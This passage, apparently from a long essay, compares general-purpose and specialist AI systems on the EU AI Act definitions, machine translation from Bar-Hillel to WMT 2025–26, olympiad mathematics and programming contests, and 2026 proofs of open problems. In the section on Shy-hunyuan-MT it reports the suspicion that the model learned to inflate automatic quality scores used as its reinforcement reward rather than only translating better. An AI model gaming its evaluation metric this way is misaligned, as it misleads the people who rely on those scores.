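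The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI models mainly by what they can do. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its maker puts it on the market. A general model sold to handle refunds is therefore still a general-purpose model under the Act.

Since "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that exceeds the threshold but does only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose. RoBERTa's published training settings imply that its training took roughly a twentieth of that computation, so it would fall below the threshold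 even before fine-tuning. GPT-3 would exceed the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the original developer keeps most of the legal duties.

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates systems separately on performance and generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues judge capabilities and ignore the process that produced them, so RoBERTa's pretraining doesn't count, and the fine-tuned model is narrow however well it scores. They classify ChatGPT as general, but only at the lowest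 level of performance, "emerging".

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a different distinction, between skill and intelligence. He argued that skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it started with and how much experience it needed. This is close to measuring how much additional work a new task takes, except that Chollet would also count the model's pretraining.

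By that measure, RoBERTa is not very intelligent despite scoring 90.1%, because it needs 41,000 questions to learn what people do without any practice. GPT-3 does better if only the examples in its prompt count as training, but much worse if the hundreds of billions of words it was trained on beforehand are included. The AI Act and *Levels of AGI* would disregard those words once the model can do the tasks.

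## Machine translation: specialists first, general models later

Fifty years before Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) used a similar kind of sentence to argue in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that computers could not translate as well as people without human help. Systems built only for translation later became useful to millions of people, and in 2018 Microsoft announced that one had matched human translators on Chinese news. General language models overtook such systems between 2023 and 2025. Most of the strongest dedicated systems are now general models that developers have trained further on translation.

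### The box and the pen

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, so a translator into German has to choose between *Stift* and *Laufstall*. English readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

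Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea from Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that anyone who can see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can work out its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers. A whole book about John might never mention how big playpens are, because the writer would expect readers to know.

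Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing facts. He called this "utterly chimerical" because it would require a universal encyclopedia. Even that wouldn't be enough, because people constantly infer new facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

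He did not say these sentences were common, and he allowed that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if any turn up, a person has to check the output, so the translation isn't fully automatic. He also warned against measuring progress by how much ambiguity a program removes. Suppose a program settles 16 words of a 20-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible renderings for each of the other four. It has cut tens of thousands of possible versions to 81, but the choices that remain are the hard ones.

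Bar-Hillel made the most careful early case for what people later called the AI-completeness of translation. He claimed that good translation requires broad knowledge of the world, and that no machine could get and use that knowledge. He inferred the second claim from the hopelessness of writing all the knowledge down, so a machine that picked it up some other way would refute that claim but not the first.

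Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, replied before the published version appeared. Masterman (1959) proposed looking for the features that Bar-Hillel's sentences have in common, and defended the more modest goal of "reasonably idiomatic" translation. One method then under discussion used a thesaurus, which groups words by topic. "Inkstand" belongs with writing, so a program would correctly translate "pen" as the French *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand". Bar-Hillel pointed out that it would also choose *plume* in "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means a playpen. The two sentences work much like a Winograd schema, because they contain the same words and can be told apart only by knowing which objects fit inside which.

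### How a neural specialist translates

Around 1990 researchers began to avoid the need for the encyclopedia by counting how people had translated words and phrases in large collections of existing translations. Bar-Hillel had already criticized "the overestimation of statistics" in his longer report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). Neural translation systems, which appeared in 2014, learn from the same kind of data but replace the counts with a two-part neural network.

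The first part, the encoder, turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. The second part, the decoder, produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, as Trinh and Le's language models did, but it bases these probabilities on the source sentence as well as the words it has already produced.

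Early decoders received the whole source sentence as a single list of numbers, and they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this in 2014 with attention. At each step, the network gives every source word i a relevance score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The decoder then uses the weighted average of the encoder's lists. Suppose it is about to translate "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence, and the scores are 3 for "pen", 1 each for "box" and "in", and 0 for the other three words. The weights are about 0.70 for "pen", 0.10 each for "box" and "in", and 0.035 for each of the rest. The word "box" therefore has some influence on whether the output is *Stift* or *Laufstall*.

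Training adjusts both parts to make human translations more probable. If the human translator wrote *Laufstall* and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8, it would be only 0.22. The network gets no definition of a playpen, so it can learn to choose the right word only if the training sentences contain enough clues, such as "toys" and "children" near the word "pen".

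In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that relies almost entirely on attention, and tested it mainly on translation. Later general language models use versions of this design, which the researchers had developed for one narrow task.

### The parity dispute

Google began replacing its phrase-counting system with a neural one in 2016. Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported that the new system reduced translation errors by an average of 60%. Bilingual raters had scored isolated sentences from 0 to 6, and the percentages describe how much of the gap to human translators the new system closed. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the improvement was

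(4.26 − 3.69) / (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.60

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced "human parity" on Chinese-to-English news translation. They meant that when bilingual raters scored translations one sentence at a time, the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the system and professional translators.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges. When the judges compared how well translations of single sentences conveyed the original meaning, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that was not significant. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. A system that translates each sentence separately can give the same thing different names in different paragraphs, and judges can't notice this if they see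 only one sentence.

Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that half of the "Chinese" test sentences were translations of English originals, and translated text tends to be simpler. On sentences originally written in Chinese, human translators did better. The parity claim therefore held only for a rather easy version of the task. But nobody disputed that a specialist system had come close to professional translators on single sentences of news, in a language pair that had been hard for machines.

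### General models take the lead

The best record of the following years comes from WMT, an annual conference whose organisers give competing systems the same unseen texts and have people judge the results. "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet", the organisers' 2023 report, covers 14 directions of translation across eight language pairs. Annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100. GPT-4, with five example translations in its prompt, was strong, but dedicated systems still beat it in several directions.

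The next report, *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024), was subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". In its rankings, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, was now in the top group for most of the 11 language pairs, while human translations were in the top group for seven.

The 2025 test was larger and deliberately harder, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The organisers collected translations from 60 systems and had people judge the most promising ones in 16 language pairs. The texts included news, social media posts, fiction and automatic transcripts of speech, all originally written or spoken in the source language. For three of these categories, they used a model to select the documents that would be hardest to translate. In most language pairs, annotators who could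 see the surrounding document marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training for the contest, came first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs. In ten pairs it equalled or beat the human translation. The table compares it with Shy-hunyuan-MT, a dedicated translation model, and ONLINE-B, a commercial translation service whose name the organisers withheld. A dash means people did not score the system.

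| From English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 | – |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 | 67.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 | – |

An agency supplied the human translations for the contest, and publishers and courts usually have translations revised more thoroughly. Annotators who look for errors may also give high marks to fiction that is correct but dull, and the only fiction translated from English was one amateur story. Still, a researcher who re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents also found fewer errors in Gemini's versions than in the human ones, though the human versions had slightly more passages that were unusually natural in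 Serbian.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have annotators compare systems directly, and added a requirement to follow instructions, such as using a formal tone or a given glossary. This puts older specialist systems at a disadvantage because they can't take instructions. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives an automatic ranking with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 near the top, along with two systems called Wayfinder and Lumen. It describes all three as general-purpose, but Lumen is a translation specialist. Wayfinder, according to its title in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is an agent system that combines several models and checks the result. Automatic rankings can be unreliable, though, and the one from 2025 was badly wrong about its winner.

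### Specialists made from general models

That winner was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters based on Tencent's Hunyuan language model. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, but human annotators usually ranked it lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the rankings differed because its builders had used automatic quality scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model learned partly to raise those scores as well as to translate better.

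Shy-hunyuan-MT still did very well for its size. In ten language pairs, it won the contest's category for open models with at most 20 billion parameters. The overall winner in English to Chinese was Algharb, a specialist made from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which scored 88.4 and beat both Gemini and the human translation. On Icelandic, another small specialist, TowerPlus-9B, scored 57.4, ahead of Anthropic's much more expensive Claude 4 at 47.8.

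Almost every entrant in 2025 used a generative language model. Charles University in Prague submitted two traditional encoder-decoder systems, with under a billion parameters each, trained from scratch for translation. Neither scored well enough in the automatic evaluation to advance to human evaluation.

Developers now usually start with a general model, train it on more text in the relevant languages, fine-tune it on good translations, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) adds a final step, in which a 14-billion-parameter model learns from a stronger model's corrections of its translations. WMT recommended that anyone starting out in 2026 build on the previous year's Hunyuan system.

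Like the RoBERTa model fine-tuned on pronouns, these specialists began as general models and were then trained for a narrow purpose, but they can keep more of their other abilities. Ricardo Rei and colleagues, who built the Tower+ models, wrote in 2025 that training for translation often damages a model's ability to converse and follow instructions. They designed their training to preserve those abilities because customers want them, so TowerPlus-9B can chat as well as translate.

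Specialist systems are still used mainly because they are cheap. The WMT organisers spent about $251 translating the main 2025 test with Gemini, which reasoned at length before answering, and about $32 with GPT-4.1. Cohere puts "Cost-Effective" in the title of the report on its translation model, *North Small Translate* (2026).

Tencent's latest specialist translation model activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), it averaged 88.5 out of 100 on four sets of translation tests, compared with 88.0 for the best general model that answered without reasoning first and 71.1 for Microsoft's translation service. Several general models beat it when allowed to reason first, including GPT-6.1 Sol at 92.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.8.

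DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 94.1, but it was also one of the two AI judges. Under a different judge, it fell to fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The specialist still scored above the models that did not reason and below the best ones that did, so its position doesn't depend on DeepSeek scoring its own translations.

### Languages that still fail

Machine translation remains much worse for languages with little written text online. Kocmi and colleagues call the 2025 translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, largely unusable. Systems often produced Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. The scores for Maasai are hard to trust because the human translation got only 9.6 and the annotators agreed less than for any other language. Either the human translation was poor or the annotators had no shared standard for judging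 it.

Egyptian Arabic has tens of millions of speakers, but Arabic speakers do most of their formal writing in Modern Standard Arabic. Many systems produced the standard language when asked for Egyptian Arabic, and scored close to zero. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, close to the human translation's 78.5. A dedicated system's average score across major languages would not show this failure.

Coverage can improve quickly when developers work on it. Hy-MT3 supports 102 languages, up from 38 in the previous version, and its score for translation between English and 64 less common languages rose from 67.8 to 92.7. But Tencent left Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, three of the hardest WMT languages, out of its test.

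Advertised coverage can also mislead buyers. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe an emergency text service in an American city that offers automatic translation in 55 languages. In September 2025 two of them visited the call centre with colleagues who speak Arabic and Nepali, and both colleagues had trouble using the service. It handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The software company had given the centre no data on the translations' accuracy, and the service doesn't tell people that a machine is translating their messages. Court and colleagues could not establish exactly what kind of model it uses, so the case is evidence about how organisations buy translation rather than about general models in particular.

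### How well Bar-Hillel's argument held up

Specialist systems learned to handle many ambiguous words. Annette Rios, Mathias Müller and Rico Sennrich tested German-to-English systems on nouns such as *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a queue. Accuracy rose from 81% for 2016 systems to 93% for 2018 systems. None of them had a universal encyclopedia. Nearby words usually show which meaning is intended, as Weaver expected, and a network can learn which words matter from millions of translated sentences. Bar-Hillel had already conceded that a thesaurus could handle one such sentence, "The pen was in the inkstand."

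"The inkstand was in the pen" is harder because the nearby words suggest the wrong meaning. Denis Emelin and Sennrich tested something similar in 2021 by having specialist neural systems translate Winograd-style sentences. In German, the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase is feminine (*die Trophäe*) and the suitcase is masculine (*der Koffer*), so "it" becomes *sie* in "it is too big" and *er* in "it is too small". Emelin and Sennrich found such sentences exceptionally hard for the specialists, which tended to rely on biases and miss the word that determined what "it" referred to. Specialists could thus handle sentences that association can solve, but they did poorly on the ones Bar-Hillel cared about, which require knowing how objects relate to each other.

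General models do much better on that kind of sentence, as GPT-3 did on the Winograd schemas, which refutes Bar-Hillel's second claim. He was probably right that nobody could write the encyclopedia and the rules of inference by hand, but developers didn't have to, because the models learn what fits inside what by predicting text.

The evidence for his first claim, that good translation needs broad knowledge, is less direct. Systems trained only on translations fell behind, and even the best small specialists begin with broad pretraining. But general models also have more parameters, were trained on far more text in each language, and can process a whole document at once. Processing the whole document would fix the inconsistent names that Läubli and colleagues' judges disliked, even without any knowledge of the world. A clean test would compare models of the same size that differ only in how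 broad their pretraining was.

The Icelandic result is also hard to explain by world knowledge alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.5 points above the human translation in Serbian but 9.9 points below it in Icelandic. The model had the same knowledge of boxes and pens in both cases, so it probably did worse in Icelandic because it was less proficient in the language.

Bar-Hillel advised against waiting for full automation and recommended having people correct machine output. In the *FACET* ranking for 2026, human translators who did this had an average rank of 1.3 and came first or second in every language pair they entered. Those who translated from scratch averaged 13.3, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5. Automatic scoring may simply favor polished text, but the ranking suggests that a human editor could still improve on the best machine translation.

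## Mathematics and programming contests: general models overtake specialists

Specialist systems led in olympiad mathematics in 2024. General models overtook them within a year, although some of the strongest contest systems are still general models with extra training for the contest. Mathematics and programming ought to favour specialists, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program against test cases, whereas judging a translation usually takes a person. A system that can check its own attempts can practise millions of times, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go, without learning anything else.

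### A specialist for geometry

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Proofs for its geometry problems often use an auxiliary construction, an extra point or line that the question doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If we add D, the midpoint of BC, then triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so their angles at B and C are equal.

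*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it has proved the theorem or can deduce nothing more. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests a point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again.

The language model learned only geometry, from proofs generated by the engine, with no human proofs. Trinh and colleagues gave the engine nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let it deduce whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some of the resulting proofs used a point that the theorem itself didn't mention, like D above. The model learned which points are worth adding from about 9 million of these proofs.

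Trinh and colleagues tested several methods on 30 past olympiad problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with handwritten rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The specialist was far ahead of the general model of the day, but its trained language model may have contributed less than the table suggests. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a program that added points at random also solved 25 of the 30 problems, and one that used simple rules of thumb solved 28. The same paper warns that programming mistakes in AlphaGeometry may have let through some faulty proofs, so an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs from the paper's own program by hand.

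DeepMind then built AlphaGeometry 2 with a faster engine and a language model that used the architecture of Gemini, Google's general model. DeepMind trained the language model from scratch on geometry, so it had none of Gemini's wider knowledge. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the past 25 years, up from 54% for the first version.

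Specialist systems soon lost their lead even in geometry. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, in which a language model works with a symbolic engine over many steps. It solved 44 of 50 olympiad problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2. It was trained on 13,000 geometry examples, about 0.004% of what AlphaGeometry 2 used, not counting the language model's pretraining.

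### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

For algebra and number theory, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language for stating mathematics exactly that comes with a program for checking proofs. A user states a theorem and then applies commands called tactics. To prove that there is always a prime number greater than n, a user can start with a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Two goals remain. The user must show that p is prime, which is true by definition, and that p is greater than n, which holds because every number from 2 to n divides n! exactly and so leaves a remainder of 1 when it divides n! + 1. Lean carries out each tactic or reports an error, and its core program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof.

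AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which the moves are tactics, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A network suggests tactics and estimates how far away a proof is, and a tree search like AlphaZero's tries them out. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into two goals that need 3 and 10 more tactics, the remaining penalty is 10 points, the length of the longer branch.

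A Go program can get all the practice it needs from self-play, because every game starts from an empty board. Mathematics has no common starting position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems to train on, and people had written far too few in Lean. A fine-tuned Gemini model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations were useful too, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

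DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on human proofs. The finished system was narrow because it could only prove or disprove statements in Lean, but it depended on a general model for most of its practice problems.

Experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into formal language by hand before AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof attempted them. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five students had solved. AlphaProof took up to three days and kept training during that time. For each hard problem, it generated many variations, such as simpler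 cases, and learned from proving them. Hubert and colleagues found that, on older olympiad problems, this training raised the share AlphaProof solved by 15 percentage points over a long search alone.

Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. "Silver-medal standard" describes this score fairly, but people had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve them, far longer than contestants are allowed.

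### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, a version of Gemini called Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. The olympiad's graders marked the proofs. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental language model, graded by three former medallists, and said the result came from general-purpose methods rather than ones designed for the contest.

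This was a large change from 2024, when DeepMind had needed two specialist systems, a group of translators and much more time. Gemini also worked without the formal checking that had helped the specialist systems. Lean could reject every faulty step of AlphaProof's reasoning, whereas a proof in ordinary language can contain a plausible mistake that nobody notices until a grader reads it.

The Gemini that won gold differed somewhat from the product that customers used. Luong and Lockhart say that DeepMind gave it extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions to consult, and general hints about olympiad problems. Google released a faster version that August and said that it reached only bronze level on the same problems. The gap may come partly from the faster version's shorter thinking time and partly from the gold-winning version's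 extra preparation. The fair conclusion is that a general model with additional mathematical training beat systems designed from the start for formal proof. Bengio and colleagues list the gold-medal scores among the achievements of general-purpose AI, which is reasonable as long as readers know about the preparation.

The problems also differed between the two years, so the seven extra points don't measure the difference between the approaches very well. Programming offers a better comparison, because OpenAI ran two of its own systems on the same problems.

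### o1-ioi against o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, split into subtasks that earn partial points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the organisers' software runs every submission against hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the 2024 problems. Both are related to o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The first, o1-ioi, was o1 with further training on programming problems and a strategy that engineers designed for the contest:

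1. The system receives each subtask as a separate problem and writes 10,000 programs for it.
2. It generates 256 test inputs and groups together the programs that give identical outputs on all of them.
3. It ranks the groups, using a learned score and the number of tests that their programs fail.
4. It submits the best programs, starting with the hardest subtask, and moves on when it has solved one.

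OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the live contest, where it scored 213 points, almost exactly in the middle of the human contestants. Fifty of its programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. It had therefore written many good programs that the selection strategy missed.

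The second system was o3, a later general model. OpenAI gave it each problem as a whole, had it write 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64 points within the normal submission limit. The paper also gives ratings on CodeForces, a website that runs programming contests and rates players on a scale similar to Elo.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
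|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | – |
| o1-ioi without its selection strategy | 1,807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with its selection strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the handmade strategy unnecessary. Some direct evidence for this comes from o3's reasoning. On problems where answers are hard to check, o3 often wrote a simple, slow program as well as a fast one and compared their outputs. This served part of the purpose of the engineers' test inputs, and nobody had told o3 to do it.

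But o3 was also a newer and stronger model than o1-ioi, trained with more reinforcement learning, and the version tested on the IOI was even newer than the one with the CodeForces rating. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of dropping the contest strategy from the effect of a better model. OpenAI would have had to run o3 with o1-ioi's strategy as well, and o3 might well have scored higher than 395.64 that way.

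The CodeForces column helps a little, because its first three rows start from the same model. Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, so an engineer who built a contest strategy in 2024 would have gained a real advantage. That advantage would have disappeared when o3, the next general model, arrived with a rating 510 points above the specialised system's. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the stronger side an expected score of about 0.95.

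o1-ioi was itself a general model with extra training, so the experiment compares two ways of improving a general model. It doesn't test narrow systems trained from scratch.

### A specialised model beats the top contestant

A specialised system did better still in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Nvidia's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra fine-tuned on solutions to contest problems. The researchers ran it unofficially on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, under the students' time and submission limits and without internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. The researchers believe this is the first time an AI system has outscored the top contestant at an IOI.

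Their method works in up to five rounds. In each round the model writes 200 programs for a problem, and a selection procedure submits ten that differ as much as possible. The judge's software returns the points each one earned on each subtask. The model then receives these results, along with some of the earlier programs, and writes 200 more. For the last round of the live contest, the researchers had the model write 1,000 programs and ranked them on tests it had generated. They used 760 Nvidia processors at the peak.

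How much of this came from specialised training? Ficek and colleagues measured the stages separately on the 2025 problems, using a much smaller model.

| Smaller model | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Before contest training, one attempt | 130 |
| After fine-tuning on contest solutions, one attempt | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning as well, one attempt | 291 |
| With five rounds of feedback | 468 |

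Fine-tuning more than doubled the small model's score but helped the large model much less, raising its score from 45.5% to 59.4% of the points in a single attempt. The large model was trained on solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general model from another company that earned 66.0% itself. With one attempt each, the specialist was therefore still worse than the general model it had learned from, and compressing it to run faster lowered its score to 52.8%. It won by making many attempts and using feedback from the judge.

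The result shows that automatic judging can make a weaker model very strong if the system built around it uses the judge well. That system needn't be especially elaborate. Without the changes made for the live contest's final round, the system averaged 521.72 over five later runs, still above the top human score. The result doesn't show that programming contests require a specialist, because GLM-5.2 might have done even better with the same feedback and enough processors.

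### From contests to open problems

Contest problems have known solutions and take a good student an hour or two. In 2026, AI systems moved on to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These problems have no specialist entrants for comparison, so the useful evidence is what kind of model produced each result and how much people helped.

The case for general models is strongest where an identifiable general model solved the problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

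Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's general models, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). According to the conjecture, any set of polynomial formulas that meets a certain condition can be reversed by another set of polynomial formulas. Akhil Mathew at the University of Chicago suggested the problem, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, ran the model. Several other mathematicians have since confirmed the result. Although people chose the problem, the model that solved it also does many unrelated things.

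Less is public about the model OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems was to find out whether their solutions can break down. Mathematicians can make a fluid behave strangely by applying awkward outside forces, but the prize version allows only a force that is mathematically well behaved, or "smooth", as Quanta Magazine explains. OpenAI proved that solutions can break down even under this restriction.

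Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* attributes the proof to an "internal model", so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had trained it specially for mathematics. The scale of the work was unusual, however. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that work on a task over many steps, found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, their combined running time was about a hundred years.

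The human contribution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work that he and Alpöge had done with AI. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge credit the basic idea of their programme to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing breakdowns with outside forces. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human plan that nobody had managed to complete. That would still be a great achievement, but weaker evidence about whether the model could have found an approach on its own.

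On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure with a modest number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table of numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted on his blog that both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean versions establish that the theorem is true, but not whether a general or a specially trained model found the proof, or how much people guided it.

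### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would limit how far the number of primes up to any given size can stray from a standard estimate. It is equivalent to the claim that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

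Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis that autumn, along with a generalisation of it. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November and released it only in Lean, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled every file, confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel. These checks found no errors.

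Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so Rubinstein also published the statements of the five main theorems and explained them. The translators had to bridge the same gap between ordinary and formal mathematics in 2024. Understanding the proof is harder than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for readers had reached 265 pages within two days of the announcement and still relied on thirteen steps it did not prove.

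Lean's role had also changed since AlphaProof, when DeepMind used it as a training environment for a specialist system. In November 2026, mathematicians could trust a proof that nobody yet understood because Lean had checked it, regardless of what kind of system had produced it.

Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He has also said he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof uses. A mathematician who knew less about the problem might not have got Claude to the right starting point, and Alpöge evidently could not have finished the proof without Claude.

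It isn't clear how general the winning model was. "Claude" refers to a family of models, so the name alone is not enough to establish which version Alpöge used or whether Anthropic had given it extra training in mathematics. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge has perhaps been better than any other individual at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage did not know how much of this was due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power, but suspected both played a part.

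## Driving and protein structure: where specialised systems lead

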